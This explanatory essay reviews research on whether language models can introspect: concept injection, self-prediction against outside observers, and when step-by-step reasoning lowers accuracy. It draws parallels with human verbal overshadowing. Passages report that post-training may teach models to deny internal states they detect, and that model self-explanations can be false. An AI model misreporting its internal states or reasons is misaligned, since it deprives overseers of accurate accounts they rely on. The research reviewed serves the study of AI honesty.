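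This had much less effect on whether Gemma could identify the concept. The researchers tested identification separately by beginning Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Gemma then named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them back to normal. Like Lederman and Mahowald's results, this suggests that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend largely on different processes.

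Pretraining on human writing alone did not produce this ability. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one. This fits Lindsey's warning that models can learn to sound introspective without being introspective.

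Post-training may also teach models to deny what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's report that it notices nothing may partly reflect training to deny having thoughts.

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues made the task easier to score in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and had the model answer with a label or "none". Only the first piece of its answer counted, so the model could not work out the answer from text it had already written. On trials with an injection, Qwen3-4B averaged 54% correct, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. Choosing a label at random would give 10%. On trials without an injection,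 the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively.

These scores are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The scores also depended on the labels. With the digits shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads strongly affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call routers, influenced which position it named. In one test, the researchers gave the group of 32 the activity from an injection at one word and gave the routers the activity from an injection at another. The model named the routers' word in about 38% to 40% of trials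 and the other word in 3% to 5%.

Macar and colleagues had found that attention heads mattered little and the parts of the network that process each position separately mattered more. The tasks may explain the difference. In Gemma's case, the injection continued up to the point where the model answered, whereas in the later study, information about the injection had to reach that point from another word.

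All of these results come from fairly old or small models. The Claude models that Lindsey tested came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5. The downloadable models mostly date from 2024 and 2025 and range from 4 billion to 405 billion parameters. None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, which may be better or worse at detecting injections.

### Labels that an outsider can predict

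Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested introspection without altering the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short sentences describing actions, such as someone telling her crying baby that she loved her, and used the model's activations to label each sentence. In one version, they trained a simple classifier to separate right from wrong actions using the activations, and labelled each sentence by which side it fell on. In another, they found the pattern in the activations that varied most across sentences and labelled each sentence as high or low on it.

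The model then saw example sentences with their labels and had to predict the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took its success as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But if the label roughly matches whether an action is wrong, the model can predict the label by judging the action.

Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer related to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. The input-only classifiers that did as well as the model were predicting the labels that were based on the most variable pattern, using the numbers that represent each word before the network processes the sentence.

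The same problem affected a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. In Singh and colleagues' test, a classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models.

These classifiers serve as an observer baseline. Their success shows that the tasks can be done without privileged access, but the models may still have had it. Failing to predict the shuffled labels is also weak evidence against introspection, because those labels depend on an arbitrary combination of activations that the model may never use.

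### Injected thoughts and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access, because the injection does not appear in the text. But they object that the injection also makes the model's state unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, a model that can tell only that something is odd will give the same answers as one that can tell that someone has altered its activations.

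They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. When the models could also choose a manipulated prompt, Llama scored near chance and mostly answered that its activations had changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test but also failed the test with three choices. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

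The mistake in the simpler test is understandable, because a prompt that declares an obsession does in a sense give the model a thought, and "injected thought" was the closest available answer. The failure with three choices is more telling but hard to interpret. The model could see the manipulated prompt, so it could have recognised it by reading. It may have failed because it could not tell where the oddity came from, but it may also have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly.

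Zou and colleagues argue that their models respond to more than the presence of something unusual, because the models reported injections no more often with random patterns of the same size as the injected concepts than with no injection. However, the researchers had chosen the injection settings and the concepts because they produced accurate reports, and had not done the same for the random patterns. In Lindsey's study, random patterns led Claude to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than the concepts.

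Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection rather than being an alternative to it. They use Lindsey's criteria, which define introspection by what a report depends on and how it comes about.

Singh and colleagues want more than accurate reports. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain measure of activity gets too high. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the activity as an internal state. They acknowledge that Lindsey defined his terms functionally, so part of the disagreement is over whether "introspective awareness" is a suitable name for what he found.

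Someone who wants to know whether a model's activations have changed could use such a rule, whatever philosophers call it. But a functional definition requires accuracy. A model that attributes the effect of a prompt to an injection is wrong about the cause, and one that says "apple" when the concept was "bread" is wrong about the content. There is better evidence that models can detect something unusual than that they can identify its cause or content. Singh and colleagues would be more convinced if models also used what they detected, for example by becoming less confident in their answers when their processing was abnormal.

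## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider does

Researchers can also test for privileged access without touching a model's activations, by comparing its predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about it. Both models get the same evidence about how the first one behaves, then predict what it will do next. If the second predicts just as well, the first did not need inside information to describe itself correctly. Morris and colleagues made a similar comparison when strangers studied people's choices of homes, but the strangers lacked the choosers' memories. With models, researchers can give both the same training.

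### Two models predicting one

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if someone gave it "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. A model that would have said "Togo" should answer "o". If the researchers had asked for the country itself, the model could have ignored the "if" and just continued the list. They also asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply immediately, because writing "Togo" first would have made the question trivial. To check each prediction, the researchers then asked the model for the answer itself in a separate conversation.

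Before training, most models did no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They then trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so greater ability cannot explain both results. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

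GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so it did not simply need more of them. Models trained to predict themselves could also predict roughly how often they would give different answers, although their training examples showed only the most likely one. When Llama predicted the second letter of an animal it would name, the probabilities it gave to different letters differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for an outsider.

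In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This also changed its answers to other questions, but the model got no new training in prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The difference was largest for questions about ethical leanings, where the model predicted its new behaviour 76% of the time, though these questions had only two possible answers. Like the driver who repeats an out-of-date lesson, a model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing its old behaviour.

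The ability did not extend to longer answers. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time but the third word only 8.6% of the time. Most models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, how long a reply would be, or whether they would change their answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" The training also did not consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

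### Running the task silently

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently doing the task. Suppose they ask a model for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers might compute the word "Fuji", and its later layers might then extract the "u".

This would explain why Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o predicts them, since only Llama has the network that produces them. It would also explain why a model's predictions change when its behaviour changes, and why they fail for later words. A model normally runs its network again for each new piece of text, but to predict a later word it would have to work out several words in a single run. The researchers did not trace the computation, so this explanation is a conjecture.

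Singh and colleagues accept that silent simulation would give a model privileged access, because an outsider cannot get the simulated answer from the prompt. But they argue that it is not introspection in their stronger sense, because the model would only have to do the task and examine the result. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar objection to *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, and one of its co-authors agreed that this was quite possible. The co-author replied that the paper claims introspection only by its own definition, which requires knowledge that does not come from training data. They added that the result was not obvious, since it is easy to design experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

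### Comparing a model with its near twins

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that a model's statements should fit similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. Similarly, a speaker who only recites how people in her town pronounce a vowel will be right about her neighbours more often than about strangers, and probably right about herself.

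To control for this, Song's group compared 21 open models, including several nearly identical versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points. If a model has privileged access, its statements should match its own internal knowledge better than they match that of a nearly identical model.

The researchers measured that knowledge by comparing the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as "The keys are here" (S₁) and "The keys is here" (S₂). The model's preference for S₁ is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), which is positive if the model is more likely to write S₁. The researchers also asked each model directly, with questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They used eight wordings and switched the order of the options. For the main comparison, they kept 294 pairs on which at least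 some models disagreed.

Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the strength of a model's stated preferences correlated only weakly with its probabilities, never above 0.25, even within a single model. Each model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. The researchers got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a passage, even when the passage was a random string of words with no right answer.

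Correlations this low left little room for a model to show an advantage. The questions were also about English, not the model's own behaviour. A person who often says "between you and I" may still know that it is considered wrong. A model could likewise state a rule correctly even if it assigned the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. The study is good evidence that a model does not judge a sentence by reading off its own probabilities, but weaker evidence about what it could report if asked how it would behave.

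The criticism of Binder's experiment is still reasonable, because that experiment included no near twins. Li, Guo and colleagues found that an older Llama model could describe a newer one's features as well as the newer one could. A near twin might also predict Llama's answers by silently doing the task itself, since its network is very similar. Llama would then share its inside information with the twin, though GPT-4o would still lack it.

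### A stricter definition of introspection

The importance of a model's advantage in predicting itself depends on what the outsider can do. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan count an accurate report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it, even without privileged access to that state. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. Her report that she has a fever is accurate, and the fever helped to cause it, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

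Under one proposed definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could analyse the entire network.

A model's sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this test with four OpenAI and Google models but asked for different kinds of sentences. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance.

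However, temperature is especially hard to report. The program applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the network can detect it only from the words the program has already picked. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report their activations.

The definition, if applied strictly, may also rule out Binder's result. Anyone able to run Llama could ask it for the next country and read off the second letter, using about as much computation as asking for a prediction. They would almost always be right, whereas Llama's predictions about itself were correct less than half the time. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder's experiment as evidence of privileged access, so they presumably have in mind an outsider who cannot run the model.

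People can often run the model to see how an edit changes its response, so Karvonen and colleagues say that predicting the change is not useful in itself. They think self-explanations are most valuable when no such check is available, as when someone wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models with no special training in predicting themselves still do it better than an outsider. In the four tasks of their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the second; predicts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step; tries to identify which of several similar prompts produced one of its replies; and writes ten clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret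 word.

On average, models predicted themselves better on these tasks than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). But the outsiders had not studied the target's behaviour, so they were easier to beat than Binder's outsiders. The researchers also did not control for similarity between models. The tasks vary in how much they can show about self-knowledge. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues, and a model asked to predict its first word could succeed just by starting to answer.

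The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because the model predicts a decision it normally makes after a long written argument. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. The model may have had information about where its reasoning would lead, or asking for a prediction may have made its answers more cautious, which would bring them closer to any decision that reasoning had made less extreme.

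The researchers looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked it to predict its decision, attention at the last position in the text was spread more evenly over the earlier words than when they asked for an immediate answer, a pattern they call "attention diffusion". Transferring this pattern to the immediate-answer run produced 23.9% of the change in the model's preference, leaving about three quarters unexplained. The mechanism also seems to involve reading the dilemma more broadly, which could improve a prediction without the model examining itself.

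### Why the results differ

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

| Study | What the model reported or predicted | Trained for the task? | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes | A different model with the same training | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 |
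| Song and colleagues, on language | The better sentence or next word | No | Other models, including near twins | None found |
| Song and colleagues, on temperature | High or low temperature | No | Other models shown the same sentence | None found |
| Naphade and colleagues | Four tasks about its own outputs | No | Models that had not studied the target | Significant on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a response | Yes | A different model with the same training | None found |

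Training helped Binder's models, but it is not enough by itself. The models in the study by Karvonen and colleagues were also trained and gained no advantage, perhaps because they would have had to simulate long replies. A strong outsider can also predict well just by reading the conversation, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in that study. Giving Opus any of three tools for reading the target model's activations did not improve its predictions.

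Models can have some advantage over capable outsiders even without training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations, averaged by model family, closed 30% to 36% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and a perfect score. Explanations by models from other families closed 28% to 33%. The advantage was consistent but small, and most of the explanations' benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply.

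### Predicting an answer and explaining it

Claude could pass a test like Binder's on 36 plus 59 by silently working out 95 and reporting that its answer would be odd. It could still wrongly say that it had carried the 1. So even if a model predicts itself much better than an outsider does, this is weak evidence that it can describe its own methods.

Lindsey similarly thinks that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that the self-prediction experiments do not show awareness of their own processing. He cites a study by Laine and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when asked which of two equally applicable rules they would use to make a decision, all the models tested did only slightly better than chance.

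## When putting a skill into words changes performance

Asking people to describe how they do a task can change how they perform it. For instance, some of the adults who had to say how they multiplied became slower and more accurate. In other cases, describing something makes people worse at what they do next, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

### Describing a robber's face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while the rest did an unrelated task. When they tried to pick him out of a line-up, those who had described him were right 25 percentage points less often.

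The finding was surprising because going over something usually helps people remember it, and worrying because police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. Later studies found smaller effects on average, and some found none. Journals also seemed to have favoured positive results, which made the true size of the effect hard to estimate.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had 31 laboratories repeat the experiment with the original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword, they looked at eight faces and chose one or said the robber was not there. Those who had described him picked him out 4 percentage points less often than those who had listed capitals (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

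But the instructions had accidentally reversed two steps. In the experiment that found the 25-point difference, participants did the filler task first and described the robber just before the line-up. A participating laboratory noticed the mistake, and the organisers decided on a second round before anyone had analysed the first. In this round, 22 laboratories used the original order. The difference rose to 16 points (12 to 20), and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction.

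Moving the description lengthened the delay between seeing the robber and describing him, and removed the delay between describing him and seeing the line-up. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which change mattered, but the answer has practical consequences for police. Witnesses usually describe a suspect some time after the crime, so if the first delay makes describing harmful, the problem could be widespread. But they also usually wait before seeing a line-up, and if the harm fades during that wait, it may seldom matter.

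### Three explanations

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first proposed that people confuse their memory of a face with their memory of the words they used to describe it. A witness who wrote that the robber had a large nose might later look for a large nose, even if the robber's was ordinary. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) describes some support for this "recoding" explanation. Describing a face harmed recognition most when researchers made people fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary. In another study, people who wrote more incorrect details were worse at recognising the face.

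Recoding cannot explain all of the harm, however. In one experiment, people saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either one harmed their memory of both. In another, describing a car harmed memory for a face, even though a mistake in describing the car could hardly have distorted anyone's memory of the face.

A second explanation is that describing shifts people into a less suitable way of thinking. People recognise a face mainly as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and they may still be focusing on separate features when they see the line-up. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without asking for descriptions. They showed people large letters made of smaller ones, such as an S made of Js. People who named the small letters were worse at identifying the robber than people who read an unrelated text, while those who named the large letters were better.

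A shift in thinking should wear off, and the effect of describing did disappear when people listened to music or worked on a maze before the recognition test. This explanation also fits the replication, where describing did more harm when it came just before the line-up. But Chin and Schooler acknowledge that researchers had rarely measured the supposed shift itself.

The third possibility is that describing a face makes people more cautious about choosing anyone. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) found that when the robber was missing from the line-up, people who had described him did better because they were more willing to say he was not there. When people had to choose a face, describing had no effect. The replication gives this explanation some support too. Among participants who answered wrongly, those who had described the robber were more likely than the others to say he was absent and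 less likely to pick an innocent person.

Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, accepts that the replication found an effect only on missed identifications. One of the 1990 experiments, however, had found an effect when people were not allowed to answer "not present". Because the robber was in every line-up in the replication, missed identifications could reflect either poorer memory or greater caution. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to explain the effect in different situations.

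The original visual memory may also survive being described. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, argue that it remains alongside the verbal memory and competes with it. They point out that describing did less harm in a 1990 experiment that gave people little time to respond, perhaps because the visual memory comes to mind first.

### Wine drinkers and mushroom pickers

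Describing an experience seems to hurt performance when people perceive much more than they can put into words. Melcher and Schooler (1996) had people taste a wine, then either describe it or do another task, and then try to identify it among other wines. Describing the wine made identification worse only for people who drank wine but had no training in it. People who did not drink wine probably noticed too little for words to interfere with, and trained tasters had words for what they noticed.

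These groups could have differed in other ways, so in 2004 Melcher and Schooler gave people different kinds of training in recognising mushrooms. Describing a mushroom harmed recognition in people trained to tell mushrooms apart by eye, but tended to help those who had learned concepts they could put into words.

Recoding could explain this pattern, because a person who can tell mushrooms apart but has few words for the differences will write a poor description. A shift in thinking could also explain it, if training by eye teaches people to see the mushroom as a whole. Either way, putting a skill into words is most likely to hurt the performance of people who have a lot of tacit knowledge and little practice in talking about it.

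### Golfers who describe their putting

Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) looked for the same effect in a physical skill. They had 80 golfers putt from 183 centimetres until they holed three in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task, and putted again until they holed another three in a row. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as those who had not.

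A moderate loss of accuracy is enough to double the number of attempts a golfer needs to hole three putts in a row. If she holes each putt with probability p, independently of the others, she needs an average of (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) attempts. That is 14 attempts if she holes half her putts and about 28 if she holes 38% of them.

Describing their putting had no significant effect on the less skilled golfers, although *Overthinking and motor skills*, a University of Michigan news report on the research, says it helped them. The "more skilled" golfers were not experts. They averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, against 54.6 for the other group, and Flegal told the university that she would not expect the effect in someone like Tiger Woods. The effect of describing a putt on the next one is separate from expertise-induced amnesia, which concerns how much golfers can say about a putt.

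Flegal and Anderson suggested that recalling facts about a golf stroke might temporarily disrupt the procedural memory that controls it. Alternatively, a golfer who has just described her stroke might keep attending to the parts she put into words. Under either explanation, describing the stroke should harm beginners' performance less, because they have little procedural skill to disrupt.

In *Novice motor performance*, Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) tested this with 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned by putting from close to the hole, where they made few errors. The others started further away and made many. Making errors encourages people to try out ideas about technique, which gives them more knowledge they can state. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing about their putting while the rest did word searches. Everyone then took 40 putts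 from a new distance.

Describing did not help either group. Among those who had learned with many errors, people who did word searches improved from 24.8 successful putts out of 40 to 30.5 as they moved closer to the hole. Those who wrote descriptions went from 26.3 to 28.8, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers had expected the opposite, that describing would do more harm to the group with more procedural knowledge. They suggest that it distorted what people knew in words and did not affect the rest of the skill.

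The evidence that describing the skill harmed performance is weak. When Chauvel and colleagues adjusted for the different distances and compared all participants, the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and it did not differ reliably between the two groups. The study is better evidence against the common belief that beginners should talk through their movements.

People with less explicit knowledge of a skill may perform it more reliably under pressure. In Lee, Acuña and colleagues' *Limiting motor skill knowledge via incidental training protects against choking under pressure*, people who trained with cues that let them plan their movements did worse when large sums of money were at stake, while people whose training limited their explicit knowledge did not. Nobody in the experiment had to describe the skill, so it shows only that explicit knowledge can hurt performance.

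Lewis and Dawkins (2015), in *Local Navon letter processing affects skilled behavior*, partly repeated Flegal and Anderson's study, with mixed results. In their first experiment, 20 regular golfers putted after each of four five-minute tasks. The golfers did no worse after describing how they putted than after reading a newspaper article, but they needed more putts after naming the small letters that made up larger ones than after naming the large letters.

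In a second experiment, experienced golfers did worse after describing a putt, describing a face, or naming the small letters, but novices did not. If describing a face can spoil a putt, the cause cannot be a mistake in the golfer's account of her stroke. This favours a shift in thinking as the explanation, but a good deal of doubt remains because the two experiments were small and disagreed about the main effect.

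### A harmful description can still be true

Verbal overshadowing shows that describing something can interfere with a later task, but not that the description was false. A witness may correctly write that the robber was a young man with dark hair and a thin face, then fail to pick him out because she is comparing individual features or has become reluctant to choose anyone. In many of the studies that Chin and Schooler review, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face.

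The studies of novice golfers did not test whether the golfers' descriptions were accurate. Chauvel and colleagues counted the words, steps and strategies in the descriptions but did not check them against a recording of the strokes. A golfer could have described her grip accurately and then missed because she was thinking about it.

False descriptions can also leave performance unharmed, like the catchers' mistaken accounts of their gaze. To learn both whether a description is accurate and whether giving it changes performance, a researcher has to compare the description with ground truth and compare how people perform with and without describing the skill.

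Interference can also make the accuracy of self-reports harder to check, because describing a stroke may change it, much as the experimenters' instructions may have changed how adults did addition.

### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Some kinds of speech should leave performance alone. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that what matters is whether a person has to say something she would not otherwise have been thinking about. They distinguish three levels:

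- At Level 1, she says aloud thoughts that are already in words, such as the running total while she adds a column of figures.
- At Level 2, she puts into words a thought that has another form, such as a mental picture of a chess position.
- At Level 3, she has to select, infer or explain. A driver who must report every hazard has to keep checking whether what she sees counts as one, and a person who must give her reasons may have to work them out.

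Ericsson and Simon predicted that only the third kind would change how people think. They also used the idea to explain the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. A participant who is asked about something she never attended to cannot remember it and has to infer an answer. This is especially likely with a well-practised skill.

They thought researchers should check what people say against other evidence rather than simply believe it. Someone who has solved a puzzle may agree that she broke it into smaller goals only because that sounds plausible. But if she names particular relevant goals, and these fit other evidence about how she solved it, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them.

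In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Simply thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently.

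Explaining therefore changed performance, as predicted, but usually for the better. This is compatible with verbal overshadowing, because the participants in the meta-analysis talked while they worked, whereas the witnesses and golfers afterwards described something that is hard to put into words. Describing a robber's features for five minutes is also closer to Level 3 than to thinking aloud, because a witness asked for every feature has to search for details she may not have noticed separately.

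Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks or in particular people even when its average effect is close to zero. Chin and Schooler describe a 1993 study in which thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that depend on sudden insight, but not at problems they could solve by analysis. In a 2002 study by Kim, East Asian Americans did worse on reasoning problems when they thought aloud, while European Americans did not. Researchers who use thinking aloud to study a skill should still include a silent group.

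### When step-by-step reasoning makes models worse

A language model's chain of thought may leave out a hint that changed the answer, but writing it can also change the answer, much as putting a skill into words can change a person's performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking makes people worse, and tested whether models also did worse when they reasoned in writing first.

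People can learn to recognise letter strings that follow hidden rules without being able to state the rules, and in some studies they do worse if they try to state them. Liu and colleagues gave models 15 strings that followed one set of rules and asked whether a new string did too. In a second task, they showed a model a face and asked it to find the same person among five pictures, all of which fitted the same short description.

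In the third task, the models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature gave the right answer for eight of them, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The models went through the list up to 15 times and were told after each guess whether it was right. People who try to explain such groupings learn more slowly, because they look for a general rule and keep getting the exceptions wrong.

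The table shows how three of the models did when they answered directly and, after the arrow, when they reasoned first.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, correct (50% by chance) | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces, correct (20% by chance) | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles, rounds needed to learn | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

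The paper's largest drop, 36.3 percentage points on the letter strings, is the difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers used GPT-4o as the baseline because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it used reasoning is a cleaner measure of reasoning's effect.

The vehicle results show most clearly what went wrong. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it stayed at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score that the general rule would give. If its reasoning stated that rule, the reasoning may have accurately described a poor method. When the researchers explicitly told models to match the licence plates, the models did as well with reasoning as without it. The problem was therefore that the models wrote about the wrong feature without that instruction, not that they wrote things down.

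The face task is a weaker parallel to the robber experiment. A witness describes a face she can no longer see, and her words may compete with her memory of it. The models still had the first picture in their input when they compared it with the others, so their reasoning could not have damaged a memory of the face, though it could have drawn their attention to features that all five pictures shared.

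### Where the human pattern breaks down

On the other three tasks, reasoning first did not consistently make models worse. People become worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such problems when it reasoned first. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the same set. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can draw on the formal logic in their training data, which the human participants had not studied.

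People are also better at judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills when they imagine tilting it than when they reason in words. Models have never handled glasses, and reasoning made no significant difference to their answers.

The last task was to choose the best of four flats from a long list of facts. In a 2004 study by Dijksterhuis, people chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Reasoning mostly helped the models, which could look back at every fact, whereas the people had seen each one for only four seconds. But the human finding may not be a reliable benchmark, because Newell and Shanks describe it as hard to replicate in their review of unconscious influences.

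The human studies were nevertheless a useful guide to where models would have trouble. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had as large an average drop in performance as the tasks taken from psychology.

### Evidence from newer models

Reasoning still sometimes lowers accuracy in models from 2026. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking for palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better on some of these tasks with its reasoning mode off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. In *BrainBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but lowered accuracy on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where a model's first answer was sometimes right.

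The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models' accuracy usually rises as their reasoning gets longer, then falls. Part of the decline could occur because models write more on hard problems. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's beliefs, found that limiting the length of the reasoning reduced failures, so length seems to cause some of them.

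Researchers disagree about why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one explanation, by Wu and others, in which every step carries some risk of error. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on the model's attention.

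Neither explanation involves words competing with a nonverbal memory, so a model that does worse after reasoning is not necessarily showing verbal overshadowing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already lost only three points on faces in 2024. The newer studies use different tasks from Liu's, so they do not show whether the leading models of late 2026 would still do worse on the tasks where verbalizing hurts people's performance.

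## What the human findings imply for testing models

Claude wrongly said that it had carried the 1 when adding, but people also misdescribe their own skills. People catching a ball are wrong about how their gaze moves, and skilled typists misplace letters on a drawing of a keyboard. We don't usually distrust typists for this, so it may seem unfair to distrust a model for a similar mistake.

### The double-standard argument

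Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human deciders are opaque, as are the programs that help decide matters such as who gets a loan or parole. Critics had called these programs opaque because a neural network develops its own way of deciding during training, and even its developers cannot say in advance what rules it will apply. A judge can give reasons for her ruling, but they do not reveal the mental processes that produced it, and people often invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it.

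Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of a program's decisions, but they think the explanation should refer to what the decider believed and wanted, as people do when they justify their actions to each other. A rejected applicant needs to know that her debts counted against her, and a description of the network's connections would not tell her that.

This is a good reason not to penalise a model for failing to describe its mechanism, but a false description should still count against it. If a program rejected the applicant because of her postcode, an explanation that cites her debts is false, even though it has the right form.

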